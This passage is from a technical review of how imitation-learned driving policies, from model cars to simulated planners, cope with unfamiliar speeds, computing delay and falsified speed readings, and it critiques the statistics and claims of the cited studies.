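The sources differ on how many laps the counts cover. Tampuu and colleagues report them as collisions in ten laps. Roosild, who ran the trials, describes the same numbers as interventions in two trials of ten laps each, with the car starting a new lap after each intervention. If Roosild's description is right, the highest possible count is 20, and the slow-trained model with three frames failed on every lap at the new speed.

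With 20 laps per condition, Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, gives a p-value below 0.001 for each of the four models, so the differences are unlikely to come from chance variation between laps. However, the test assumes that laps are independent, and it does not account for variation between training runs. Each row of collisions comes from a single trained network, and another network trained on the same recordings from a different random start might have crashed more or less often.

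### The teacher managed both speeds

Tampuu and colleagues attribute the failures largely to a task shift, in which the same image requires different steering at a different speed. Their data collection complicates this explanation, because the teacher was itself a single-frame model and one frame gives almost no indication of speed. In the sample frames in their preprint, the only visible difference between speeds is a slight blur in fast turns.

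The teacher must therefore have steered nearly the same way for the same image at both speeds. Its steering was sharper on average in the fast recordings, but probably because a faster car reaches different positions in a bend, and the teacher steered more sharply from those positions.

The teacher, a single policy that takes one frame as input and has no information about speed, also got round the track at both 0.7 and 1.1 m/s. Roosild deleted the passages in which it touched a wall, so its collision rate is unknown, but nearly all the remaining frames belong to complete laps. The other models' collisions are therefore not evidence that the two speeds need incompatible policies.

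More likely, each model had copied the teacher only in the positions the car reached at one speed. When the slow-trained model drove fast, the car ran wide into places that were not in its training recordings. The teacher had learned from drives at several speeds, so it had examples of how hard to steer from there. If so, much of the failure came from a policy-induced shift that the change of speed set off.

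Human drivers can feel how fast they are going, so recordings of them would also contain a task shift. Models trained on such recordings might do worse at a new speed than these models did.

### Activations at an unfamiliar speed

A model that takes in three frames also receives different input when the speed changes. In the preprint by Tampuu and colleagues, the mean squared difference between pixels in consecutive frames was 22.4 in the slow recordings and 38.2 in the fast ones. This increase does not show that the network responds differently, because large pixel differences can be irrelevant to it.

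For each input, the network's last layer before the output produces 256 numbers, called activations. Tampuu and colleagues treated these as a point in space and measured its average distance to the five nearest points from the training data. If new inputs lie farther out than held-back inputs from the trained speed, the network is working in a region where training did not adjust it.

For slow-trained models, the mean distance was 0.81 on held-back slow recordings and 1.82 on fast ones. For fast-trained models, it was 0.81 on fast recordings and 1.21 on slow ones. The researchers then measured how well the distance alone could separate inputs by speed, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen input at the new speed has a larger distance than a randomly chosen one at the trained speed. A value of 0.5 is no better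 than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The values ranged from 0.718 to 0.932, depending on the model, the distance measure and the point in the network.

Roosild had earlier used the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training activations hardly vary. This gave an AUROC of 0.9998. A monitor based on such a distance could presumably detect when a car is driving at an unfamiliar speed, at least on this track.

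The recordings differed in more than speed. Lighting could vary because the track stood next to a large window and the building's lamps dim automatically, and the fast frames were slightly blurred. A reviewer asked about the lighting and requested the results of a control that removes these differences. In the control, the researchers imitated fast driving by skipping frames in the slow recordings, so that an input of frames 0, 1 and 2 became frames 0, 2 and 4. This increases the change from frame to frame but keeps the individual images and the car's path the same.

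The activations still moved away from the training data for every model, distance measure and point in the network, with p-values below $10^{-20}$. Thousands of overlapping samples easily produce p-values this small, so they establish that the effect exists but are a poor measure of its size. Tampuu and colleagues name the rank-sum test, although the signed-rank test is the appropriate one for paired samples like these.

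Roosild's steering errors give a better indication of how much the unfamiliar change between frames matters. In the thesis version of the control, skipping frames doubled the apparent speed but raised the error only from 0.071 to 0.077. On the real fast recordings, the slow-trained model's error rose from 0.0888 to 0.1298. The comparison is rough because the starting values differ, but it suggests that the unfamiliar change between frames causes only a small part of the rise in open-loop error.

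It is harder to judge how much the input shift contributed to the collisions. The single-frame models had almost no input shift and crashed anyway. The three-frame models crashed on nearly every lap at the new speed, but they had other disadvantages. In a reply to a reviewer, Tampuu and colleagues suggest that these networks took longer to compute and that 20,000 frames were too few for an input three times as large. Driving the car slowly and giving the network only every second frame would isolate the effect of the shift. The input would then resemble fast driving, while the car and the track stayed as they were in training.

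### Shifting the labels to allow for delay

Uduste recorded a skilled human driver at 8.32 s a lap, or about 2 m/s, so that delays would have more effect. The single-frame network took 24 ms to compute a command, and Uduste added artificial waits of 25, 50, 75 and 100 ms. At 2 m/s, the car travels about 5 cm in 24 ms. With the longest wait, the delay is 124 ms and the car travels about 25 cm, roughly a third of the track's width.

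Uduste's remedy was label-shifting, which pairs each frame with the steering the driver gave 50, 100, 150 or 200 ms later, rather than at the same moment, so that the network learns to output the command that will be right when its computation ends. Two further models learned the steering from 50 and 100 ms before the frame, which delays their commands further.

For each combination, Uduste increased the speed until the car crashed regularly, lowered it slightly, and let the car attempt about 25 laps. The table gives the average time of the successful laps in seconds. A dash means the car could not complete a clean lap at any speed. Bold marks combinations that kept up with the training data, which Tampuu and colleagues define as being no slower than the average training lap time plus two standard deviations, or 9.14 s.

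| Steering labels taken from | 24 ms computing delay | 49 ms delay | 74 ms delay | 99 ms delay | 124 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms earlier | 10.3 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 50 ms earlier | 9.3 | 9.7 | 11.8 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| The same moment (no shift) | **8.5** | **8.6** | 10.1 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 ms later | **7.4** | **7.8** | **9.1** | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| 100 ms later | – | **8.0** | **8.5** | 9.4 | 10.6 |
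| 150 ms later | – | – | – | **8.1** | **9.1** |
| 200 ms later | – | – | – | – | – |

Tampuu and colleagues also mark the 9.3 s result as a pass, although it does not meet their own limit. Uduste used a looser limit of 9.4 s.

Without a shift, the model kept up with the training data at delays of 24 and 49 ms but not at 74 ms. A shift of 50 ms extended the range to 74 ms, and with a shift of 150 ms the car kept up at 99 and 124 ms. However, the model with the 150 ms shift could not complete a lap at delays of 74 ms or less, because its commands came too early.

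Uduste found that models with larger shifts turned into corners too early when the car went slowly, as Roosild's fast-trained models had. None of Uduste's models had been trained on driving below racing speed, so the car had to pick up speed on a straight or with a human steering.

The table makes label-shifting look more reliable than it was because its times cover only successful laps. Uduste's appendix shows that in the four bold results at delays of 74 ms or more, between 40% and 68% of laps ended with the car stuck and needing help. Tampuu and colleagues describe the times as ones that the cars could reliably achieve, but these failure rates do not fit that description.

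The results at 49 ms are better evidence that the method works, because the shifted model was both faster and safer. With a 50 ms shift, the average lap time fell from 8.6 s to 7.8 s, and the share of laps that needed help fell from 12% to 4%. At 24 ms, the same shift gave the fastest laps of all, 7.4 s, but the share that needed help rose from 12% to 20%.

### Late commands and infrequent commands

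Longer computation delays the car's commands and makes them less frequent, and Tampuu and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not separate the two effects. The car processes one frame at a time, so it can still handle nearly all of the 20 frames a second when computation takes 24 or 49 ms, but it makes at most eight decisions a second when computation takes 124 ms.

The models trained on earlier labels make it possible to roughly separate the effect of late commands from that of infrequent ones. The unshifted model averaged 8.5 s a lap with a computing delay of 24 ms and 12.5 s with a delay of 124 ms, which made its commands later and its decisions far less frequent. The model trained on labels from 100 ms earlier, with a computing delay of 24 ms, also gave commands 124 ms late but still made 20 decisions a second. It averaged 10.3 s. Late commands therefore explain about 1.8 of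 the 4 seconds lost as computing time grew, and infrequent ones explain most of the remaining 2.2.

This calculation assumes that a model trained on old labels drives like an ordinary model with extra delay. It also relies on one trained network for each shift and on top speeds that Uduste judged by eye. Still, it suggests that label-shifting can solve only part of the problem, because shifting the labels doesn't change the number of decisions the car makes. The calculation may also explain why the cars needed help so often at long delays. Uduste noticed that at high speed the car sometimes missed the moment when it had to turn.

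Shifting the labels too far caused a different problem. The models trained on labels shifted by 150 and 200 ms could not make small corrections, and once the car began to veer slowly towards a wall, it hit the wall. A single frame may show little sign of a correction the driver will make a fifth of a second later.

Uduste also found that open-loop error was a misleading guide to performance on the track. The model with a 200 ms shift had a lower error than the one with a 150 ms shift but never completed a lap. The models with labels from 50 ms earlier and 50 ms later had similar errors, but their best lap times were 9.3 and 7.4 s, respectively.

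This is weaker evidence against open-loop testing than it appears. The model with labels from 100 ms earlier had a mean absolute error of 0.49 on the test recordings, which Uduste counts among the better results. But its validation loss during training was usually a mean squared error of about 0.06, which implies a mean absolute error of at most about 0.25. The validation frames came from the same drives as the training frames, often only 50 ms away from one, so that loss understates the error on new drives. A difference in lighting, or an error in aligning the test recordings with their labels, could also account for part of the gap.

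### From a model track to a road

One reviewer asked whether the findings would scale to larger vehicles. Tampuu and colleagues multiply their two speeds by ten, comparing them to about 25 and 40 km/h on a real car. The comparison is fair for delay, because a car ten times as long and ten times as fast travels the same fraction of its own length in 50 ms as the model car does.

Tyre forces do not scale in the same way. The model car can turn on a radius of about 0.7 m, which at 1.13 m/s produces a sideways acceleration of 0.19 g. A full-size car on a 7 m radius at 40 km/h would need 1.8 g, far more than ordinary tyres can provide, so its driver would have to slow down. The experiment therefore reproduces the effects of late steering better than those of tyre slip. Each set of recordings also had a single, nearly constant speed, whereas a driver on a real road would vary the speed from bend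 to bend.

Tampuu and colleagues state that in a real car travelling at 100 km/h, a command delayed by 50 ms takes effect 1.2 m late. The correct distance is 1.39 m, since 100 km/h is 27.8 m/s. The error makes the effect of delay look smaller than it is, but it doesn't affect their results.

### Predicting speed instead of throttle

The Tartu cars depended on a person to hold their speed steady. Fowler, Keahey and Esquivel Morel (2023), in *Road To Reliability*, fitted a 1:18 scale car with a sensor that measures how fast the wheels turn. Their network predicted steering and the car's current speed, instead of the steering and throttle percentage that the standard Donkey Car network predicts. The car could use the sensor to regulate its motor. Their abstract describes speed as an additional input to the network, but in the experiment it was an output.

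A given throttle percentage produces different speeds on different surfaces, so a car that copies throttle settings can end up at a speed that its training data did not contain. Fowler and colleagues trained a throttle network and a speed network on the same recordings and ran each for five ten-minute trials on two oval tracks. They counted an error whenever both front wheels left the track or the car stopped for more than five seconds. On a track of orange tape on carpet, both networks made few errors or none. On a printed mat, the throttle network made 7.27 times as many errors as the speed network, though their conclusion gives the figure as 7.47.

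The speed network also drove much more slowly. On the mat, the throttle network's successful laps were 2.85 times quicker, so it probably covered many more laps in its ten minutes, and the difference in errors per lap may be closer to 2.6 times. The speed network's slower driving could explain much of that remaining difference. Fowler and colleagues did not test either network at a chosen unfamiliar speed, which would have shown whether predicting speed helps with the failures that Roosild found.

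## Simulated driving at speeds outside the training data

Roosild's small cars hit the walls when their speed changed by a factor of 1.6. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result. They trained a planner only on city streets and roundabouts. It had slightly fewer collisions on test roads that included highways, with target speeds of up to 90 km/h, than on familiar roads.

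### A city planner on the highway

The planner drove in a two-dimensional traffic simulator built on a map of Parma, Italy. It learned from about 35 hours of driving by a rule-based program that had access to the other vehicles' future movements. The average speed in this data was 6.36 m/s, with a standard deviation of 3.71 m/s. The top target speed on the highway, 25 m/s, is five standard deviations above that average.

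The planner's input is a drawing of the scene from above, not camera images. The drawing is 192 m on each side, with the car in the middle. Pixel values along the car's route encode its current speed, those on the road surface encode the speed limit, and those of other vehicles encode their speeds. The planner outputs a sequence of accelerations and path curvatures for the next 3.2 seconds. The car carries out the first pair of values and the planner plans again, 20 times a second.

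The network uses a technique called flow matching to move a fixed starting sequence towards a plausible one. It can do this in one large step or several small ones, and Ceresini and colleagues tested it with one step and with ten.

| Measure | Familiar, 1 step | New, 1 step | Familiar, 10 steps | New, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 9.25% | 7% | 3.75% | 2.75% |
| Episodes entirely on the road surface | 82% | 96% | 93.75% | 98% |
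| Average share of route completed | 92.37% | 93.51% | 98.12% | 98.32% |

Ceresini and colleagues conclude that the planner generalizes reliably to unfamiliar conditions. That may be true of the conditions they tested, but the table provides little evidence about speed because it combines results from new highway and city scenarios, all set in other parts of the map. The paper also doesn't report the speeds the car reached.

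The new scenarios are probably easier, too. Highways have gentler bends and fewer close encounters, which is also how the paper explains the better scores. The one-step results support this explanation. Cutting the planner from ten steps to one makes its output cruder. This lowered road compliance by 11.75 percentage points on familiar scenarios but only 2 points on new ones, where precise steering evidently mattered less.

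Collisions are a poor measure of steering in this simulator because other vehicles caused most of them, by hitting the car from behind or cutting in too closely. Road compliance isn't much better on a highway, since a car can wander across several lanes without leaving the road surface. The researchers write that the planner never left the road on highways, so the 2% of new episodes in which it left the road must have been in the city.

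In the paper's videos, the car had more trouble staying in the centre of its lane at highway speeds. The paper gives no figure for this, and its comfort measures use only changes in forward acceleration, so weaving would not affect them. A curvature error of 0.001 per metre, held for one second, moves the car 2 cm sideways at 6.36 m/s and 31 cm at 25 m/s.

The sample is also small. The researchers describe 400 familiar and 100 new episodes, but a 2.75% collision rate does not correspond to a whole number of episodes out of 100. Three collisions in 100 episodes would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 8.5%, which includes a rate twice that on familiar roads. The true uncertainty is larger because the 100 episodes come from only ten scenarios.

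The planner can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so it needs 104 m to stop from 25 m/s, but the drawing extends only 96 m ahead. Even a perfect planner with these limits would hit a queue of stationary traffic at that speed unless it could steer around the queue. The collision rate was low, so the test probably contained few such hazards at full speed.

A fair test of speed would keep the road, the starting positions and the distance driven the same and change only the speed. For example, the planner could drive the same empty stretch of highway at 30, 50, 70 and 90 km/h. The slowest run would show the effect of an unfamiliar road at a familiar speed, and any further decline in performance at higher speeds would be due to speed. Driving fast is harder for any planner, so a comparison with a second planner trained on highway driving would show how much of that decline comes from the gap in the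 training data. The main measure should be the distance from the lane centre in metres.

### Asking a model for a particular speed

Another approach is to tell the model how fast to drive. *Can Users Specify Driving Speed?* (Shao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bench2Drive-Speed, which extends Bench2Drive by giving the model a target speed and an instruction to overtake or follow. The benchmark has 48 routes of varying difficulty. Its Speed-Adherence Score measures how closely the car's speed matches the target, and a separate score covers overtaking.

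Shao and colleagues trained models to follow a target speed by relabelling ordinary recordings, because recordings of drivers following speed instructions are expensive to collect on real roads. If the car was doing 8 m/s shortly after a given frame, they treated 8 m/s as the target speed for that frame. They also made 2,100 clips of an expert following real speed requests, and found that models trained on relabelled data did about as well as models trained on expert demonstrations. Following a target speed did not make ordinary driving worse, but overtaking on request remained difficult.

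Relabelling adds no examples at speeds outside the recorded range. Every target comes from a speed that somebody drove, so the method teaches the model to choose among recorded speeds.

A model that ignores speed requests will sometimes drive at the requested speed by chance, so measuring speed adherence also requires a baseline. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* provides one by running models with and without speed control on the same 48 routes. The models marked CLAP-AD use a planning method that the paper introduces.

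| Model | Accepts a speed request | Speed adherence | Driving Score | Success Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP-Speed | Yes | 69.23 | 29.66 | 18.75% |
| Hydra-NeXt | No | 68.53 | 69.87 | 39.58% |
| SparseDriveV2 | No | 51.13 | 94.63 | 60.41% |
| UniAD | No | 54.22 | 18.90 | 4.16% |
| UniAD with CLAP-AD | Yes | 79.41 | 75.15 | 41.67% |
| VAD | No | 61.63 | 40.23 | 20.83% |
| VAD with CLAP-AD | Yes | 75.51 | 90.52 | 52.08% |
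| TFv6 | No | 69.64 | 92.59 | 58.33% |
| TFv6 with CLAP-AD | Yes | 82.53 | 88.47 | 50.00% |

TCP-Speed was built to follow speed requests, but its overall adherence score is slightly lower than that of TFv6, which doesn't receive them. TCP-Speed scores higher on the easy routes (76.18 against 70.75) and lower on the hard ones (62.81 against 69.86). A model can therefore score about 70 on adherence without following speed requests.

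### Scoring speeds that the expert did not drive

CLAP-AD learns the path by imitation but does not imitate the expert's speed. It considers seven speeds from 0 to 12 m/s and scores each for collisions, traffic lights and stop signs. At test time, it discards any speed that scores below a threshold and picks the remaining one closest to the requested speed. If none remains, the car brakes. Separate controllers handle the steering and the speed.

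The training labels for these scores come from simple physics. For a stop line at distance $d$, a car at speed $v$ must brake at

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

The score is 1 if $a$ is at most 2.5 m/s², falls steadily above that, and reaches 0 at 4 m/s². With the line 10 m ahead, 7 m/s requires 2.45 m/s² and scores 1, 8.5 m/s requires 3.61 m/s² and scores 0.26, and 10 m/s scores 0. At a threshold of 0.3, the car could choose 7 m/s but nothing faster. The collision label comes from moving the car along its planned path at each speed and measuring how close it gets to the recorded positions of other road users.

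Simulated driving gives the model information that behavioural cloning cannot provide about speeds the expert did not choose in a given scene. The labels are approximate, because other road users might have reacted differently to a faster car. The camera images still come from the expert's drive.

TFv6 shows the drawback of speed control most clearly because it already drove well. Its adherence rose by 12.9 points, but the number of successful routes fell from 28 to 24 out of 48. The much larger improvements in UniAD's driving are harder to interpret because the researchers also trained it to recognize the colour of traffic lights, which the original model had never learned.

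In a further experiment, closer to Roosild's, the researchers kept the trained weights fixed and changed only the selection rule, taking the fastest of the speeds that passed the threshold instead of the median. On the 220 standard Bench2Drive routes, this raised UniAD's speed relative to surrounding traffic by 44% and VAD's by 40%. UniAD's Driving Score fell from 74.29 to 69.53 and its Success Rate from 49.09% to 40.45%. VAD's Driving Score barely changed, from 75.04 to 74.54, and its Success Rate rose slightly.

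These losses are small compared with those of the model cars. CLAP-AD still rejected speeds it rated unsafe, though, and the seven speeds were chosen to cover ordinary city driving, so the training data probably contained similar ones. The highest is 43 km/h, and the researchers say that highways would need a wider range and a score for speed limits. The experiment shows that one set of weights can drive at several speeds, but it does not test a speed beyond the training data.

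*Control-ITRA* (2025) describes a driving model that takes a target speed, and reports closed-loop tests with seven targets in five unfamiliar locations. The model followed low targets well, with little effect on safety. At higher targets, it reached the requested speed less often and collided more. The rarity of high speeds in its training data may have contributed, but the test roads were also single-lane and unsuited to fast driving, and higher speeds leave any driver less time to react. The tests can't separate these possible causes.

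### Racing cars and hurried robot arms

Racing researchers have mostly tested policies on new tracks rather than at new speeds. *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing* (2022) tested several imitation methods on small F1TENTH race cars, including on a map not used in training. *End2Race* (2025) reports that every policy in that benchmark completed the training track, but none generalized to new ones. It also mentions a racing policy that fails above 2 m/s, but that policy learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour instead of copying a driver. Its network is also slow to compute, so delay may partly explain the failure.

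Robot arms allow a more direct test, because researchers can run a trained policy faster than the human demonstrations it learned from. In *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) doubled the movements commanded by a policy that picks up a can in simulation. Its success rate fell from 92% at normal speed to 66%, and its successful attempts became only 13% shorter.

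The arm's controller caused much of this poor tradeoff. It limits the hand's movement to 5 cm along each axis per control period and cuts larger commands down to that limit. The policy was already moving the hand at close to this limit when carrying the can, so faster commands had little effect. It moved more slowly when approaching and grasping the can, so faster commands took full effect there and brought the arm into unfamiliar states.

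Li and colleagues also trained new policies on sped-up demonstrations. When the demonstrations were played at double speed throughout, the policies succeeded only 60% of the time, because many of the examples called for movements that the controller couldn't perform. Speeding up only where the combined movement stayed within the controller's limit raised the success rate to 96%, with a smaller gain in speed. Tyre grip sets a comparable limit for a car, and a driving model trained on recordings played at double speed could likewise call for turns that the car can't make.

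*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot-arm policy on demonstrations by remote operators. The operators sent the arm target positions, which it followed imperfectly, with an error that changed with speed. The policy therefore learned to predict the positions the arm had actually reached, and a more precise controller followed those predictions. The system also slowed down for delicate movements and allowed for computing delay. It ran up to 4 times faster than the demonstrations in simulation and up to 3.2 times faster on real robots. For a car, the equivalent is to predict a path instead of steering commands.

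### Possible reasons for the difference from the small cars

The highway planner and the small cars differ in so many ways that no single cause stands out. One obvious difference is that the planner receives its own speed as an input, while Roosild's networks did not. At 25 m/s, however, the pixel values that encode speed are outside the range in the planner's training data.

A driving policy can perform worse with an unfamiliar input than without that input. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, used reinforcement learning to train racing policies in the game Gran Turismo 7, then tested them on unusual cars held out of training. On a rallycross track, a policy that received each car's specifications completed a lap with 85% of these cars, while a policy without the specifications did so with all of them. The policy without specifications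 also did better on a second track (95% against 91%), but worse on a third (82% against 90%). The specifications describe the car rather than its speed, so these results are only a rough parallel to the effect of unfamiliar speed readings.

The planner also outputs curvature, while the small cars output a steering command, but this difference probably explains less than it seems to. A tenth-scale car needs a wheel angle of over 20° to follow a bend of 0.7 m radius. At the speeds Roosild used, slip would add less than 1° to that angle if the car understeers like an ordinary one.

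Delay may matter more, because the highway simulation applies each command before the scene moves on. The simulated car therefore covers no distance during the 25 ms that the network needs to compute a command, whereas a real car at 25 m/s would travel about 0.6 m. The simulation does include a learned model of how a real Lexus responds to commands, which may explain some of the poor lane centring, but the result depends on how accurate that model is at highway speed.

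Steering late also matters much less on the highway than on the small track, where the cars had tight bends with walls close by. On a bend of 500 m radius, a car that turns 1 m late is only 4 cm off its line after 20 m, compared with 40 cm on a bend of 50 m radius.

The planner's training data contained many speeds, whereas each of Roosild's models learned from only one. The teacher model, which handled both test speeds, had also learned from several. Varied training data may therefore help even without a speed reading, though the teacher never had to drive faster than its own recordings.

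Ceresini and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that the drawing from above removes visual details that differ between roads, and that flow matching makes the planner's output change smoothly when the input is unfamiliar. The single-frame small cars are evidence against the first as a full explanation, because they crashed even though their images barely changed with speed. The second is untested because the researchers did not train an ordinary regression model on the same drawings. They also did not run the planner without its speed reading or with an added delay, although both experiments would be fairly easy in their simulator.

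## Recorded drives with the speed reading altered

Ceresini and colleagues' highway planner received the car's speed as an input, as do most planners tested on recorded drives. Researchers can find out how much a planner relies on this input by replaying a recorded drive with the original camera images and a false speed reading.

### Why planners receive the car's own motion

A plan for the next three seconds has to start from the car's current speed, which a single image hardly reveals. Planners also have to correct for how far the car moved between images when they combine images from different moments into an internal map of the surroundings, called a bird's-eye view. Without this correction, moving objects can blur in the map, as Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*.

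A planner can use ego status, the car's measured speed, acceleration and yaw rate, both when it builds the bird's-eye view and when it computes the path. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that developers had overlooked how using ego status in the bird's-eye view affects planning scores.

### A planner without cameras

Li, Yu and colleagues trained a small network, Ego-MLP, whose only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a driving command such as "turn left". They compared it on nuScenes with UniAD and VAD, two camera-based planners that detect road users and road markings before planning. They also tested BEV-Planner, a simpler camera-based planner of their own, and a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed.

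| Planner | Where ego status enters | Displacement error | Plans with a collision | Plans that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Bird's-eye view | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| UniAD | Both points | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Nowhere | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Bird's-eye view | 0.72 m | 0.54% | 2.72% |
| VAD | Both points | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
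| BEV-Planner | Nowhere | 0.55 m | 0.59% | 4.26% |
| BEV-Planner | Both points | 0.35 m | 0.34% | 3.16% |
| Straight ahead at current speed | Only input | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | Only input | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |

Ego-MLP matched the best camera-based planners on displacement error. Its collision rate was 0.04 percentage points higher than VAD's, a difference of about two plans out of the 5,119 scored. Without ego status, UniAD and VAD had larger displacement errors than the rule that ignores the road.

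The last column shows some benefit from cameras. Ego-MLP's plans crossed the road edge almost twice as often as those of the best UniAD version, and the straight-ahead rule's plans crossed it far more often than Ego-MLP's. But most nuScenes driving is straight, so a planner that can't detect bends has only a slightly higher average displacement error.

### False speeds and blank images

VAD and Ego-MLP could plan differently despite their equal scores. To test this, Li, Yu and colleagues separately altered the images and the speed reading given to the VAD version with ego status at both points. The detection score in the table measures how well VAD located other road users.

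| Alteration | Displacement error | Plans with a collision | Plans that cross the road edge | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Snow added to images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% | 36.1 |
| Fog added | 0.45 m | 0.30% | 2.78% | 34.3 |
| Glare added | 0.44 m | 0.26% | 2.63% | 41.7 |
| Rain added | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
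| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed reading raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |
| Speed reading set to 100 m/s | 208 m | 9.38% | 27.0% | 45.5 |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing, but its displacement error rose by only 9 cm. Halving the speed reading raised the error by 2.8 m. Setting the speed reading to zero improved the road-edge score because VAD then planned for the car to stay where it was, which kept it on the road.

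The errors at the moderate false readings are almost exactly what a planner would make by continuing at the reported speed. The scores appear to average the error over half-second points up to 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and then to average those three values. A constant speed error of $\Delta v$, in metres per second, then gives a displacement error in metres of

$$\frac{0.75 + 1.25 + 1.75}{3}\,\Delta v = 1.25\,\Delta v$$

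*PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the average speed in nuScenes as 5.1 m/s. Halving the speed reading or raising it by half therefore changes it by about 2.55 m/s, which would produce an error of 3.2 m. A zero reading would produce an error of 6.4 m. VAD's errors were 3.19 m with the reading halved, 3.20 m with it raised by half, and 6.16 m with it set to zero.

The formula and VAD's error no longer agree at 100 m/s, where the formula gives 119 m and the error was 208 m. No nuScenes recording includes speeds near that, so nothing in training determined VAD's response.

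Blank images barely changed the displacement error of the VAD version with ego status, but they raised its collision rate by about 60%. In VAD without ego status, they raised the displacement error from 1.25 to 4.33 m. VAD can use its cameras to estimate how far it will travel, but it hardly does so when a speed reading is available. Later work sometimes overstates how little the images matter. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners*, a 2026 paper, describes these results as showing that open-loop scores barely change when a planner loses its perception input.

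### AdaptiveAD and the same test in closed loop

Tang and colleagues argue that the design of such planners is the root cause, because ego status enters the bird's-eye view so early that the planner can plan without relying on the scene. Their alternative, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One builds its bird's-eye view without ego status and proposes a plan from the scene. The other receives ego status and proposes a plan based mainly on the car's motion. Another network combines the two proposals, starting from a summary of the scene.

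The scene branch lacks the correction for the car's movement, so the researchers trained it to imitate the other branch's sharper map, mostly around other road users. They say some speed information could leak through this training, but they expect the amount to be negligible.

They then falsified the speed reading for both VAD and AdaptiveAD. The displacement errors and collision rates below come from nuScenes, the PDM Scores from NAVSIM, and the last two columns from closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive.

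| Planner and speed reading | Displacement error | Plans with a collision | PDM Score | Driving Score | Success Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, true | 0.61 m | 0.28% | 81.2 | 44.35 | 16.91% |
| VAD, zero | 5.54 m | 2.18% | 51.5 | 14.63 | 3.45% |
| VAD, halved | 3.05 m | 0.63% | 78.5 | 41.22 | 13.18% |
| VAD, raised by half | 3.22 m | 1.05% | 67.9 | 22.78 | 7.27% |
| VAD, 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 6.26% | 22.1 | 6.14 | 0% |
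| AdaptiveAD, true | 0.47 m | 0.12% | 86.4 | 49.47 | 19.23% |
| AdaptiveAD, zero | 4.08 m | 1.13% | 61.4 | 19.91 | 5.82% |
| AdaptiveAD, halved | 2.41 m | 0.25% | 84.6 | 45.81 | 16.44% |
| AdaptiveAD, raised by half | 2.74 m | 0.76% | 76.6 | 29.88 | 9.54% |
| AdaptiveAD, 100 m/s | 5.06 m | 4.86% | 30.7 | 9.42 | 0% |

Tang and colleagues emphasize that setting the speed reading to zero raised VAD's displacement error by over 800%. By the same calculation, AdaptiveAD's error rose by 768%. AdaptiveAD had a smaller error in metres than VAD under every alteration, but it still largely followed the reading. Its error was 2.41 m with the reading halved and 2.74 m with the reading raised by half. A planner that continued at the reported speed would have an error of about 3.2 m in either case.

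The clearest improvement is at the impossible speed of 100 m/s, where AdaptiveAD's error was a third of VAD's. However, Li, Yu and colleagues measured an error of 208 m for VAD at that speed, 14 times the 14.93 m that Tang and colleagues measured. Tang and colleagues used a reimplementation of VAD that apparently received ego status only in the bird's-eye view.

VAD's displacement error was almost the same whether the speed reading was too low or too high, but its closed-loop Driving Score fell by 7% with the low reading and 49% with the high one. A planner given a low reading tends to plan a shorter path, which leaves more room ahead, and Bench2Drive's standard protocol does not penalize slow driving.

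With its speed reading halved, VAD still completed 13.18% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 16.91% normally. If VAD had merely copied the reading, it would always have planned to continue at half its true speed, and the car would have kept slowing down until it stopped. Other information must therefore have made it speed up again.

It is hard to tell which part of AdaptiveAD helps. Tang and colleagues added its components one at a time, but reported only ordinary displacement error and collision rates for the intermediate versions. Splitting the planner into two branches raised the displacement error from 0.57 to 0.62 m and lowered the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15%. The team did not alter the speed reading for these versions, which would have directly tested their claim about the root cause.

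### Why copying the car's motion pays

In recorded driving, the best simple prediction of a car's next movement is its current one. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) measured how well this works for speed on nuScenes in *Speed in the Blind Spot*. Predicting that the car would have the same speed three seconds later gave an average error of 4.1 km/h. Always guessing the median speed gave 10.7 km/h, and the best of ten vision-language models (general-purpose networks that answer questions about images) did little better from video alone, at 10.6 km/h.

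A planner in training can therefore remove most of its error by copying the speed reading, long before it has learned to recognize a red light. Li, Yu and colleagues found that training error fell very quickly when BEV-Planner received ego status. That planner's bird's-eye view responded mostly to the area immediately around the car, and often behind it, whereas the version without ego status responded to the road ahead.

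Researchers call the general problem causal confusion, in which the model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a car whose camera can see the dashboard. A hazard makes the driver brake, and braking turns on an indicator light. Because the light is on in most frames where the driver is braking, a model can learn to brake in response to the light. It then imitates the recording well, but when a hazard first appears the light is still off, so the model has no cue to start braking.

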